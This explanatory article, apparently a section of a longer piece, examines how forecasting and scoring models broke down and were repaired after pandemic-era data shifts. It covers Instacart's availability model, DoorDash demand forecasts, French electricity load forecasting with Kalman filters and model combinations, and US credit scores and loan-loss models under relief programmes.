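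The found rate reached about 75% in May. Schaaf told Acosta in *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* that it later climbed back above 90%. The repairs' share of this recovery is unknown, because shoppers were also finding fuller shelves. *What can stockouts tell us* found that temporary stock-outs in most countries and sectors rose sharply early in the pandemic and then gradually declined, although shortages of food and drink persisted in the United States. To separate the two effects, Instacart would have had to run the old and new models on the same orders and publish the results.

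### How long should the retraining window be?

Schaaf's team had to choose between more data and fresher data. Consider an item that shoppers found 80% of the time before a shock and 20% of the time after it. Customers order it four times a day, and engineers estimate its availability by averaging the results in the window. Five days after the shock, the true chance is 20%, and the estimates look like this:

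| Window | Share of data from after the shock | Average estimate | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 18% | 69% | 3.8 points |
| 10 days | 50% | 50% | 6.3 points |
| 5 days | 100% | 20% | 8.9 points |
| 3 days | 100% | 20% | 11.5 points |

Sampling error is the random error that comes from having few observations. It shrinks with the square root of their number, so the 10-day window has √(28/10), or about 1.7, times the sampling error of the 28-day window. The increase is worth accepting here because the shorter window brings the average estimate 19 points closer to the truth. Cutting from five days to three only increases sampling error, because the five-day window already contains no old data.

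If the shock is mild, however, the longer window gives a smaller error. Had the item's availability fallen from 80% to only 75%, the typical total error after five days would be about 5.6 points with the 28-day window and 7.0 with the 10-day window. Since a shortage affects some goods severely and others hardly at all, no single window suits a whole supermarket.

The table also assumes a constant number of orders. If orders grow by 20% a day after the shock, as Instacart's did in March, the new data accumulate faster. After five days they make up 28% of the long window and 64% of the short one.

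*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) gives a method that uses the data to choose the window's length. It compares the estimate from each longer window with those from shorter ones. A difference too large to be due to chance suggests that the longer window contains outdated data. For steady drift, the paper gives a best window length proportional to Δ^(−2/3), where Δ is the largest change from one period to the next. If Δ grows eightfold, the best window becomes a quarter as long.

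Experiments in other fields show that a short data window can reduce performance once a shock has passed. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested windows of 100 to 2,000 observations for an anomaly detection model. After a shift, the model with the largest window adapted more slowly than the one with the smallest but ended up performing better. However, in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026), accuracy stopped improving once the window exceeded 100 production batches, so there was little reason to keep older ones.

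Engineers who shorten a model's training data window in a crisis should lengthen it again as new data accumulate. A drift alarm can help them decide when to shorten it. A Kalman filter doesn't need a fixed window because it updates the model after each observation.

### Changing what the app offers without retraining

Retraining takes time because the model needs enough new examples. As a faster control, Instacart later added adjustable thresholds for the score an item needs before the app offers it. When a threshold is raised, customers see fewer items, but shoppers find more of what customers order.

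A hypothetical store with 1,000 items illustrates the trade-off. The model scores 400 items at 0.95, 300 at 0.85, 200 at 0.75 and 100 at 0.65. Before a shock, the scores are well calibrated. Afterwards, the true chances of an item being available in the four groups fall to 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%, but the model has not yet adjusted its scores. Customers order each offered item equally often.

| Threshold | Items offered | Found rate before | Found rate after | In-stock items hidden after |
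|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 85% | 69% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 900 | 87% | 74% | 20 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 91% | 81% | 120 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 95% | 90% | 330 |

A store that used a threshold of 0.80 before the shock can get its found rate back to about 90% by raising the threshold to 0.90. It then offers 400 items instead of 700 and hides 330 that are on the shelves. The found rate doesn't count these hidden items, so the store would appear to have fully recovered if that were the only measure.

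Raising the threshold works only if items with higher scores are still more likely to be in stock. In the example, the scores are too high, but their order is right. If every item had the same 69% chance of being in stock after the shock, the found rate would be 69% at any threshold, and raising it would only shrink the selection.

Instacart can set different thresholds for different retailers, places and product categories, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unwieldy. In *Instacart’s Item Availability Architecture*, Prescott gives an example with three models, three product categories, four retailers, two regions and eight groups of users, which makes 576 combinations. The engineers instead set one base threshold per model and add a correction for each category, retailer, region or user group, so the same example would need only 3 base thresholds and 17 corrections. When baby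 formula ran short, they changed only the correction for formula.

### DoorDash's demand forecasts

DoorDash, a US meal delivery company, faced a similar problem and lengthened its retraining window. Its model forecasts orders for each region and half-hour so the company knows how many drivers it needs. If the forecast is too low, food arrives late, and if it is too high, drivers wait without earning.

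*Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Austin Cai, 2020) reports that the model began to severely underpredict demand when restaurants closed their dining rooms. It had learned that people eat out more between March and May. Its performance then partly recovered without retraining, probably because its inputs include recent demand, such as the number of orders a few days earlier.

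Cai, an engineering intern, expected old data to hurt the forecasts, so he tried training on fewer examples from before the pandemic. He also tried using fewer examples from the pandemic's volatile first phase. Both changes made little difference or made the forecasts worse. Expanding the training data from eight weeks to a full year improved the forecasts significantly.

This is consistent with Instacart's experience. Instacart shortened its window during the shock, when most of its data were out of date, whereas Cai's post appeared in September, after months of pandemic data had accumulated. DoorDash's model could learn lasting patterns from old data, such as how orders vary by weekday, and take the current level of demand from its inputs. A year of data would also have included the spring surge, which had dropped out of an eight-week window by late summer.

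DoorDash's measure of success was more direct than a found rate. The company wants a certain share of its forecasts to be too high, because having too few drivers has different consequences from having too many. Each day it calculates the share that were too high, weighting busier regions and times more heavily, and checks whether that share falls within a target range. In a three-week test, the old model was within the range 67% of the time and the new one 95%. If DoorDash counted by day, that is 14 and 20 days out of 21.

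Both models were tested on the same three weeks, so calmer conditions cannot explain the difference between them, though they might explain Instacart's recovery. But the test was short, and Cai had changed several things besides the window. He aimed the model at the middle of the target range instead of its upper edge, and replaced raw dates and times with the day of the week and the distance from mealtimes. The 28-point gain came from all these changes combined. DoorDash then used the new model for half of its forecasts to check the effect on the business, but the post includes no figures for late meals or drivers' earnings.

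In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*, analytics managers said they had put their machine learning demand forecasts on hold and used moving averages or just the previous day's shipments instead. One said the automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well".

### Later shortages

Instacart reports that cancellations due to missing items also spiked during later, smaller crises, such as floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons. These events were more local or affected fewer products than the pandemic, so a threshold for one category or region could address them without hiding goods elsewhere.

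The company also replaced the model with one that uses several time spans at once. According to Instacart, one part estimates an item's usual availability from the past 7 to 180 days. Another detects departures from that level over the past half-day to 30 days, for example when a hurricane causes a run on bottled water. A third combines the latest report from a shopper or retailer with how long the item usually takes to return to the shelf.

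The period of orders used to estimate an item's usual availability depends on how often people buy it. A week of orders at one store may be enough for organic bananas, while a rarely bought product may need 180 days of orders from across the country. This eases the trade-off between recent data and enough data, but a nationwide average is a poor guide to what is in stock at a shop that has just flooded.

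According to Prescott, the share of orders in which shoppers found every item had returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2023. The found rate, a less strict measure, had recovered much earlier. Instacart reports that the new model did better in experiments and cut computing costs by about 80%, but it has not published found rates for the individual shortages. The part of the model that reacts to the latest report covers only items seen in the previous ten hours, about 1% of the catalogue. For most other goods, the model recalculates availability once a day.

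## Electricity demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

Grid operators publish national electricity demand, so a French team could run standard and repaired forecasting models over the same weeks of the first lockdown and compare their errors. Instacart never published a similar test of its old and new models on the same orders.

Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment, and storage capacity is small compared with consumption. Producers and grid operators therefore plan a day ahead which power stations will run, using a forecast of demand for each hour or half-hour. They have to call on reserves if the forecast is too low, and they schedule more power stations than they need if it is too high.

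### How a generalized additive model works

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe the kind of model that their employer EDF, the main French electricity provider, uses as its lead forecasting tool. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate effect for each input:

demand = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + error

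Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve fitted to past data. The temperature curve, for example, is high on cold days, when people heat their homes, and can rise again on hot days, when they run air conditioning. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) shows that demand depends heavily on temperature in France, where electric heating is common, and much less in Germany. Because the effects are separate, a forecaster can see how much each input contributes.

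The French model's calendar inputs are the day of the week, the time of year and whether the clocks are on summer time. Its weather inputs are the current national temperature and versions of it smoothed over the preceding hours and days. It also uses demand at the same time of day one day and one week earlier. The weight on the previous day's demand depends on the day of the week, because Monday's demand is normally well above Sunday's. There are 48 separate models, one for each half-hour of the day.

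Using recent demand as an input lets the model adjust only partly to a sudden drop. Suppose a simplified model takes 60% of its forecast from recent demand and 40% from normal demand for the date and weather. Normal demand is 60 gigawatts (GW), and a lockdown cuts demand to 51 GW. Once all the recent-demand inputs have fallen to 51 GW, the forecast is 0.6 × 51 + 0.4 × 60 = 54.6 GW, which is 3.6 GW too high, and it stays that way for as long as the lockdown lasts.

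### The French forecasts in March 2020

France's lockdown officially began at midday on Tuesday 17 March 2020, but electricity demand had already changed on the Monday. With businesses closed and people at home, demand was lower than before for the same weekday, hour and temperature, which is a concept shift. Demand on working days also began to follow a daily pattern much like Saturday's.

Obst and colleagues trained the model on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested it on three later periods. Its mean absolute percentage error, the average size of its errors as a percentage of actual demand, was 1.39% from September 2019 to 15 March 2020. It rose to 4.83% from 16 March to 15 April, then fell to 3.12% from 16 April to 7 June as people's behaviour stabilised. A second measure, which gives extra weight to large errors, rose from 1,085 megawatts to 2,961, then fell to 1,753.

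The model kept predicting too much demand. A standard correction that extrapolates from the model's latest errors lowered the first month's error only to 4.28%.

All these tests used observed temperatures, but a real day-ahead forecast has to rely on predicted ones, so the errors are probably somewhat smaller than they would have been in live use. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all had the same advantage.

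The 4.83% is the model's error before experts corrected it by hand, and EDF acted on the corrected forecasts. The team warns that poor forecasts are expensive and threaten the grid's operation, but gives no figure for extra costs and describes no power cut. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a 1% reduction in forecast error saves a utility several hundred thousand dollars per gigawatt of peak demand. That suggests the lockdown errors could have been costly, but it is unknown how much of the cost the experts prevented.

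Label delay was hardly a problem. Meters show actual demand within about a day, so engineers could start repairing the model almost at once.

### Letting the model's weights move

Refitting every curve in the model would take far more lockdown data than anyone had in March. The team instead froze the curves and gave each one a weight, θ, that could change:

forecast = θ₀ + θ₁f₁(x₁) + θ₂f₂(x₂) + …

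This leaves only about ten numbers to update in each half-hour's model. If a lockdown halves the difference in demand between working days and weekends, the model can match the change by halving one weight, without relearning the shape of the curve.

A Kalman filter, a method for updating an estimate each time a new measurement arrives, then adjusts the weights. With a single weight, the daily update is:

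new θ = old θ + K × (actual demand − forecast), where K = Pf / (Pf² + σ²)

P is the remaining uncertainty about the weight, and σ² is the size of the random fluctuations in demand. When P is large, the filter treats a forecast error as a sign that the weight is wrong and corrects it sharply. When P is small, it treats the error as mostly noise. Each new observation reduces P, and then the filter adds back a quantity Q, the amount by which the weight may change from one day to the next:

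new P = P − P²f² / (Pf² + σ²) + Q

Q determines how quickly the model reacts. With Q set to zero, P had become so small after years of data that the filter barely responded to the lockdown, and its first-month error was 4.81%, almost the same as the standard model's. Choosing Q to fit the pre-lockdown data reduced the error to 3.66%.

Finally, the team made Q very large on a single day, 16 March. This break makes the filter allow for a large change in the weights without assuming its direction. In a simplified case with one weight, where demand falls from 60 GW to 51 GW and stays there, the filter at first corrects about 5% of an error without a break and 80% with one.

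| Day of lockdown | Actual demand | Forecast without a break | Forecast with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GW | 60.0 GW | 60.0 GW |
| 2 | 51 GW | 59.6 GW | 52.8 GW |
| 3 | 51 GW | 59.2 GW | 52.0 GW |
| 4 | 51 GW | 58.8 GW | 51.7 GW |

The break does not improve the first day's forecast, because the filter has not yet received any lockdown demand data. After that, it closes most of the gap at once. On the French data, it cut the first month's error to 2.73%. With Q at zero on every day except the break, the error was 2.79%, so most of the improvement came from that single day's setting.

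A filter that always corrected 80% of its error would forecast poorly in ordinary times, because it would copy each day's random fluctuations into the next forecast. Someone therefore has to decide when to apply the break. This is fairly easy for lockdowns, because governments announce them, but other disasters may change demand without a clear starting date.

The researchers also tried two other ways to update the model. The first gave data steadily less weight as it aged, a gradual version of the shorter retraining window that Instacart used, and had an error of 3.94%. They had used a normal year to choose how quickly the weights fell, so the rate was probably too slow for a lockdown. The second, fine-tuning, started from the model's old coefficients and adjusted them all to fit the new data in a limited number of small steps. It did about as well as the break, with an error of 2.78%.

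Before the lockdown, the model had learned that demand jumps from Sunday to Monday and drops from Friday to Saturday. During the lockdown the days became more alike, and fine-tuning corrected for this by sharply lowering Monday's coefficient on the previous day's demand and raising Saturday's.

### Borrowing changes from Italy

All of these repairs need local data before they can work. But Italy had locked down on 9 March, so the team could use Italian data to estimate how a lockdown would change demand in France.

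To adapt a model of French electricity demand to the lockdown, researchers fitted a similar model to Italian demand from 2015 to 2019, then fine-tuned it on data from 28 February 2020 onwards and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied those changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added the results to the French model's coefficients. They left out the time-of-year effect, which is specific to each country.

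On 16 and 17 March, when there was almost no French lockdown data to learn from, the transferred model's error was 1,984 MW, about a third less than the standard model's 3,005 MW. The Kalman filter with a break had an error of 2,674 MW.

The advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month and the model began to apply the wrong changes. Its error rose from 4.11% over the first month to 6.09% in the later period, nearly twice that of the unrepaired model. When the team started from the Italian changes and fine-tuned on French data, the errors for the two periods were 2.81% and 1.72%. Fine-tuning on French data alone gave 2.78% and 1.80%, so starting from the Italian changes made little difference over a month.

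Transfer from an earlier-hit place is therefore most useful as a temporary forecast for the first few days. The evidence for this covers two days in one country, and the method requires an earlier-hit place that responds in a similar way. Germany's demand depends little on temperature, so it would have been a less suitable source than Italy for any change involving heating.

### Why a bad forecast improved the combination

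Nobody could know in March which of these methods would do best, so the team also combined them. An algorithm gave each of 12 forecasts a weight and kept updating it according to how much that forecast had helped so far.

One of the 12 was the standard model run as if every day were a Saturday. It had the largest error in the first month, 6.09%, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. A weighted average of forecasts that are all too high is also too high, and including one that is too low can bring the average closer to actual demand. For example, if actual demand is 51 GW, a 60/40 mix of a 54 GW forecast and a 47 GW forecast gives 51.2 GW, even though the lower forecast is less accurate than the higher one.

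| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes transferred from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without Saturday | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
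| Combination with Saturday | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Adding the Saturday forecast cut the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, below the best single method's 2.73%. In the later period, the other forecasts had lost most of their upward bias, and including the Saturday forecast made the combination very slightly worse.

The team built this combination after seeing how demand had behaved, including its resemblance to Saturdays, so the 2.54% error shows what was possible with hindsight rather than what EDF could have achieved on 16 March. That error was still about twice the pre-lockdown level. The repaired forecasts came close to normal accuracy only in the later period.

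### A competition against a simple rule

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a 2021 competition in which teams had to forecast a city's electricity demand without knowing the outcome. IEEE DataPort, the data-sharing platform of the engineering association IEEE, hosted the competition. Teams used data up to 8 a.m. to predict demand for every hour of the next day. The organisers released the actual demand day by day, for 30 days in January and February 2021.

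The teams competed against a simple rule that repeated demand from the latest complete day of the same type, such as a weekday or a Sunday. Of the 37 teams that entered, 20 finished, but only nine clearly beat the rule. The top five had errors 20 to 30% lower than the rule's, while the sixth to ninth improved on it by 10% or less. A stricter test, which compared several forecasts at once, could not distinguish the teams in sixth to tenth place from the rule.

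The rule did well without retraining because the latest similar day already reflected people's new behaviour. This gives some support to the analytics managers who replaced their machine learning forecasts with moving averages in 2020.

De Vilmarest and Goude, who wrote the French study with a third researcher, won the competition. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes their entry, which combined many forecasts, several of them adapted with Kalman filters. The entry's average error was 10.84 MW, about 1% of the city's average demand of 1.1 GW.

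A GAM trained only on data from before 2020 had an error of 22.7 MW over the same days, even with a correction based on its latest errors. The tenth-placed team had an error of 15.4 MW, which was not significantly different from that of the simple rule of repeating a recent day. Ten months after the first lockdowns, an unadapted model therefore still did considerably worse than this rule.

The one-day break had helped during the 12-week test in France, but it made forecasts worse in the competition. When the winners tried a break on 1 March 2020 with Q otherwise at zero, the GAM's error rose from 17.0 to 28.4 MW. After such a break, the filter counts data from the spring lockdown as heavily as data from the most recent weeks, and the lockdown data was probably a poor guide by January 2021. The best single forecast, at 11.2 MW, came from a simpler linear model whose weights could change substantially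 every day. A newer method called VIKING, which estimates from the data how fast the weights are changing, reached 11.5 MW with the same linear model.

De Vilmarest and Goude also adjusted their method by hand during the competition. On 8 February, for example, they used only the forecast that had done best over the previous week. If they had kept their original set-up throughout, their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. EDF's experts had a better reason to intervene in March 2020, because they knew about a lockdown that the model had no input for. De Vilmarest and Goude were mostly reacting to a few recent results, which could easily have been due to chance.

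The competition provides little evidence of how forecasting methods perform in the first week of a disaster, because the teams had about ten months of pandemic data to train on. Farrokhabadi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the methods would withstand other events. They add that large combinations of models are expensive to maintain, although the ability to adapt to sudden changes might justify the cost.

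### Using phone data to measure activity

Weather and calendar data do not reflect lockdowns, so several researchers added mobility data to their forecasting models. These data, usually derived from mobile phone locations, show how many people are travelling, shopping or at work.

*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) tested the use of mobility data to forecast electricity demand in simulations for regions of the United States and Europe. Few mobility records covered the pandemic, so the method transferred what it learned between regions. The paper reports that the method outperformed conventional ones more than threefold. The comparison does not show how much mobility data would improve a model that already adapts to recent demand.

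In France, energy prices soared in 2022, many nuclear plants were offline, and the government asked people to save energy. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) found in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* that demand from 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023 was 10.6% lower than expected for the temperature and time of year. The two most important changes in the data from 2018 to 2023 were the start of this period and the start of the first lockdown.

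The researchers used records from the mobile network operator Orange to estimate how many people were at work. They then tested forecasts from September 2022 to February 2023 with and without mobility data.

| Model | Error without mobility data | Error with mobility data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAM | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| GAM with a Kalman filter | 1.9% | 1.7% |
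| Combination of forecasts | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Mobility data improved every model in the table, but adapting to recent demand with a Kalman filter helped the GAM much more. The filter cut the GAM's error by 1.6 percentage points, and the mobility data cut it by 0.2. Forecasters also cannot tell directly from a count of people at work whether those people turned down the heating at home.

A forecasting model can use an extra input, such as mobility data, only while someone supplies it. Google stopped updating its public mobility reports in mid-October 2022, just as the French energy-saving period began. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) also notes that diverse mobility data are hard to obtain. A simpler option is to add an input that indicates when lockdowns are in force. Zimmermann and Ziel found that this improved forecasts made weeks to a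 year ahead during the pandemic, but a model needs data from at least one lockdown before it can learn how the input relates to demand.

### Preparing for one shock with data from another

Researchers also used the energy crisis to test whether methods developed for the pandemic work in a different crisis. Doumèche and colleagues (2025) start from an additive model and multiply each effect by a factor that changes smoothly over time. They recompute these factors as new data arrive, using an exact formula instead of the Kalman filter's step-by-step updates.

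The team tuned the model's settings on data from April and May 2020, during the first lockdown. Engineers normally use the most recent data, but the team wanted a period that contained a sudden change. Over the winter of 2022–23, the model had an error of 1.5%, compared with 3.0% for the same model without the changing factors and 1.8% for the best earlier methods.

This is stronger evidence about new shocks than the competition provides, because the settings came from one crisis and the test from another. But both crises took place in France and reduced demand. The second developed over about five weeks, from early September to 10 October, which gave the models time to adjust. A six-month average is weak evidence of how they would perform in the first days of a sudden change, or in a crisis that raised demand.

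The same paper reports an error of 9.9 MW on the 2021 competition data, compared with 10.9 MW for the winning method. The improvement is probably real, since the paper gives at least a 90% chance that its model is more accurate. However, its researchers worked with data that had been public for years, whereas the original teams had to submit each forecast before seeing the outcome.

### Pretrained models and wrong weather inputs

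Newer forecasting models do not need years of local data. Developers train them on large collections of real and artificial time series from many fields, often by hiding parts of a series and having the model fill them in. The model then takes recent demand as input and predicts what comes next, without any training on that grid. Some models can also use weather forecasts and the calendar.

Researchers disagree about whether these models are ready for use on a grid. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 54 energy datasets. The best, Chronos-2, had a median error about 23% lower than XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method trained on each dataset. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found errors of 7.7% to more than 14% without further training, which it describes as far too high for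 running a grid. The two findings are compatible because a model can beat a common alternative and still not be accurate enough. The second study also covers individual solar and wind sites, whose output is harder to predict than national demand.

In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) tested how forecasting models perform when inputs such as the weather forecast are wrong. They compared Chronos-2 with models trained from scratch, including TimesNet, a neural network designed to model repeating cycles. One of their three datasets came from an unnamed North American utility and had temperature as its only weather input. They added random errors to the temperatures for the day ahead. The moderate errors were about as large as the typical error of a simple statistical temperature model, and the severe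 errors were five times that size.

| Temperatures for the day ahead | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|
| Not supplied | 2.69% | 3.14% |
| Exact | 1.99% | 2.24% |
| Moderate noise | 2.58% | 2.47% |
| Severe noise | 5.62% | 5.33% |

Chronos-2 was more accurate than TimesNet with exact temperatures, but TimesNet overtook it as the noise increased. With severe noise, both models did much worse than with no temperature forecast. If an operator has good reason to think a weather feed has failed, removing it may therefore be safer than continuing to use it.

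Real weather forecasts can also have consistent errors, which are easier to correct. The temperature forecasts supplied for the 2021 competition had an average error of 3.0°C. Reusing the latest available reading for the same hour of the day would have reduced it to 2.1°C. The winners learned the pattern in past errors and used it to correct the forecasts, which reduced the average error to 1.7°C.

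These tests don't cover the problem of March 2020, when temperature readings were accurate but demand was lower than usual for a given temperature and weekday. A model could forecast well from noisy temperatures and still predict far too much demand in a lockdown. None of the three datasets that Kaljevic and colleagues used includes 2020.

Pretrained models might adapt quickly to such a change, because they take recent demand as input and would not need refitting. Like a Kalman filter, however, they would have no lockdown data to use in forecasting the first day. Testing them on the 2020 lockdowns could overstate their accuracy, because their training data may include demand from that period. A fair test requires a shock that happened after the training data were collected, or a simulated one.

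## Credit scores and loan-loss models under pandemic relief

A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, whereas an electricity demand forecast can be checked against meter readings within about a day. In 2020, while lenders faced this delay, government relief changed both the data in credit files and the number of people who defaulted.

Lenders rely on two kinds of model. The first, the credit score, compares the risk of individual borrowers. The Equifax score that many US researchers use predicts whether someone will fall 90 or more days behind on a debt within 24 months (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021, *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*). Its formula is secret, but *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists payment history, loan balances and credit card utilization (the share of a card's limit that the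 borrower is using) as the main inputs to such scores. The types of credit, new accounts and the length of the person's credit history also count.

A loan-loss model forecasts how much a whole portfolio of loans will lose. Banks use it to decide how much money to set aside and to test whether they could survive a recession. Unlike credit scores, it takes economic variables such as the unemployment rate as inputs.

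In 2020, loan-loss models predicted a wave of defaults that pandemic relief prevented, while credit scores rose during a recession.

### Why loss models predicted too many defaults

For years, a rise in unemployment was followed by a similar rise in defaults a few months later, apart from a period after the 2009 recession. Models trained on that history forecast soaring defaults when US unemployment jumped in March and April 2020. *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020) reports that late payments and write-offs fell instead. Stimulus cheques and extra unemployment benefits kept up household incomes, and lenders let people postpone payments.

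deRitis, an economist at Moody's Analytics, blames a missing variable. Borrowers stop paying because they lose income, and unemployment is a good substitute for lost income only while benefits replace a steady share of people's pay. Suppose a model has learned this rule:

default rate = 1% + 0.5 × unemployment rate

Suppose a loan-loss model predicts 3% defaults at 4% unemployment and 8% at 14%. Suppose also that benefits replaced 40% of lost pay in the years covered by its training data, so the unemployed lost 60%. If relief now replaces 90%, they lose only a sixth as much as before, and each point of unemployment adds about 0.08 points of defaults. The true default rate at 14% unemployment is then about 2.2%, down from 3% at 4% unemployment, while the model predicts 8%.

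This is a concept shift because the same unemployment rate now corresponds to a different default rate. As in Barboza and colleagues' medical example, the model had no data on what caused the change.

deRitis gives no figures for the errors at individual banks, and relief did not protect every kind of loan. Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, cites research on marketplace lending, in which investors fund loans through an online platform. The probability of default there rose from 5.6% to 7.9% during the pandemic.

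Banks could not stop forecasting while they built new models. deRitis describes some temporary repairs:

- **Override the forecast by hand.** He considers the adjustments largely educated guesses.
- **Change the input.** Modellers can enter an "effective unemployment rate" that allows for benefits. In the example, 14% would become 2.3%. deRitis thinks auditors may object to this more than to a well-documented override.
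- **Interpolate.** A bank that trusts its estimates for the first and third quarters can draw a line between them and ignore the second.

A more lasting fix is to train models on income, but income data can arrive late, and wages alone leave out benefits, rental income and dividends. Breeden, who works for a modelling firm, tried an index of people receiving any income, including government support, but it could not capture the effects of paused loan payments.

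### Why scores rose in a recession

The CARES Act, a US relief law of March 2020, gave many borrowers a right to forbearance, a temporary pause or reduction in payments. Homeowners with federally backed mortgages could pause payments for up to a year, and the government automatically paused payments on its own student loans. It later extended both programmes. Lenders may normally report a loan in forbearance as past due, but the law required them to report accounts with pandemic relief as up to date, or "current".

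Some loans went from late to current in credit files without a payment. About 8% of the mortgages that entered forbearance by May 2020 were already delinquent, and credit files showed only about 30% of those as delinquent throughout, according to *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Some of the borrowers caught up by paying. For others, the company handling the loan changed its status in the credit file but still reported it to investors as delinquent.

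The average household credit score was about 712 before the pandemic and rose by seven points between March and September 2020, even though unemployment reached 14.8% in April. Kowalik and colleagues found that scores took three years to rise by the same proportion after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The lowest scores rose the most, with the 5th percentile up 16 points and the median up 5.5.

Mortgage borrowers who took forbearance saw their credit scores rise by an average of 14 points in the year from March 2020, compared with 7 points for those who never did, according to Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021). Subprime mortgage borrowers, with scores below 620, gained 57 points. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because scores that are unusually low at one moment tend to recover.

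Credit scores rose more for mortgage borrowers who had taken forbearance than for other mortgage borrowers, even though the first group was having more trouble with its other debts. Its delinquency rate on cards, car loans and other consumer debt rose by one percentage point over the year, to 5.8%, while the rate for other mortgage borrowers stayed at about 2%.

Lenders could not treat everyone in forbearance as a bad risk, because from June 2020 on, 30 to 40% of these borrowers made their mortgage payment in any given month. Many had apparently applied in case they lost their income.

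### Forbearance or card repayments?

Researchers within the US central bank disagree about why scores rose. Goodman and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Board, attribute the rise mainly to forbearance. The lowest scores departed from their earlier trend just after relief began. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers, delinquency fell most for mortgages and student loans, the debts for which the law required forbearance. These borrowers' total debt fell only modestly, though they used a smaller share of their credit card limits.

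Kowalik and colleagues at the Boston Fed attribute the rise in credit scores mainly to households paying down their credit cards. They compared changes in households' scores with changes in each type of debt from March to June 2020. Card variables explained 20 to 25% of the differences in score changes between households, while mortgages, car loans and consumer finance loans each explained 2 to 5%. A ten-percentage-point drop in utilization, the share of available card credit in use, went with a nine-point rise in the score. They estimate that lower utilization accounts for about 30% of the score increase in the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40 to 45% in the rest.

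Forbearance protected the credit scores of the people who used it. In 2019, households with no other late debts lost 13.7 points when they missed a quarter's mortgage payments. In 2020, similar households in forbearance lost 0.9 points. But fewer than 2% of all households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying, so this protection had little effect on the average score. The average rose by 4.4 points in the second quarter and would have risen by 4.14 without it.

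That calculation probably understates the effect of forbearance. It leaves out student loans and follows households that were up to date before the pandemic, so it misses late mortgages that became "current" on paper. On the other side, Goodman and colleagues rely on the timing of the changes and on which debts improved, and do not estimate how many points forbearance added. Neither paper settles the question. Card use explains less than half of the rise in the Boston estimate.

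The two explanations also overlap. Homeowners who took forbearance cut their card balances by 23% in a year, compared with 15% for other mortgage borrowers. Someone who skips a mortgage payment can use the money to pay off a card, which raises their credit score because they are using less of their available credit.

The reason a score rose matters to a lender. A borrower who has paid off a card owes less, so a higher score is at least partly deserved, even if the balance returns when shops and restaurants reopen. But a borrower whose unpaid mortgage is reported as current still owes the same amount, and the credit file is misleading. Both papers predicted that the increases would at least partly reverse once relief ended.

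### Calibration and ranking power

Lenders turn a score into a probability by looking at how often people with that score defaulted in the past. Consider a band of scores in which 4% of borrowers normally default. If a fifth of its members now carry an 8% risk, the band's default rate becomes:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%

A lender with 10,000 customers in the score band expects 400 defaults and gets 480, although every score looks normal. The score has lost calibration, but it may still have most of its ability to rank riskier borrowers below safer ones.

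The Gini coefficient measures how well a credit score ranks borrowers by risk. It compares every borrower who defaults with every borrower who repays, and equals the share of these pairs in which the defaulter has the lower score minus the share in which the defaulter has the higher one. A value of 0 means the score ranks borrowers no better than chance, and 1 means every defaulter scores lower than every borrower who repays.

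The table starts with 1,000 people in each of three bands. In the last row, relief has moved 250 people from the low band to the middle one, where they make up a fifth of the band and are riskier than the rest.

| Situation | Defaults, low band | Middle band | High band | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relief | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Everyone's risk doubles | 16% | 8% | 4% | 0.32 |
| 250 people move up a band | 8% | 4.8% | 2% | 0.27 |

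Doubling everyone's risk makes the score badly calibrated but hardly affects how it ranks borrowers. Moving people up a band worsens both calibration and ranking, though the three bands remain in the right order. The move leaves the total number of defaults at 140, so the harm to a lender depends on whom it accepts. If it lends only to the middle and high bands, its default rate rises from 3.0% to 3.6% without any change in its rules.

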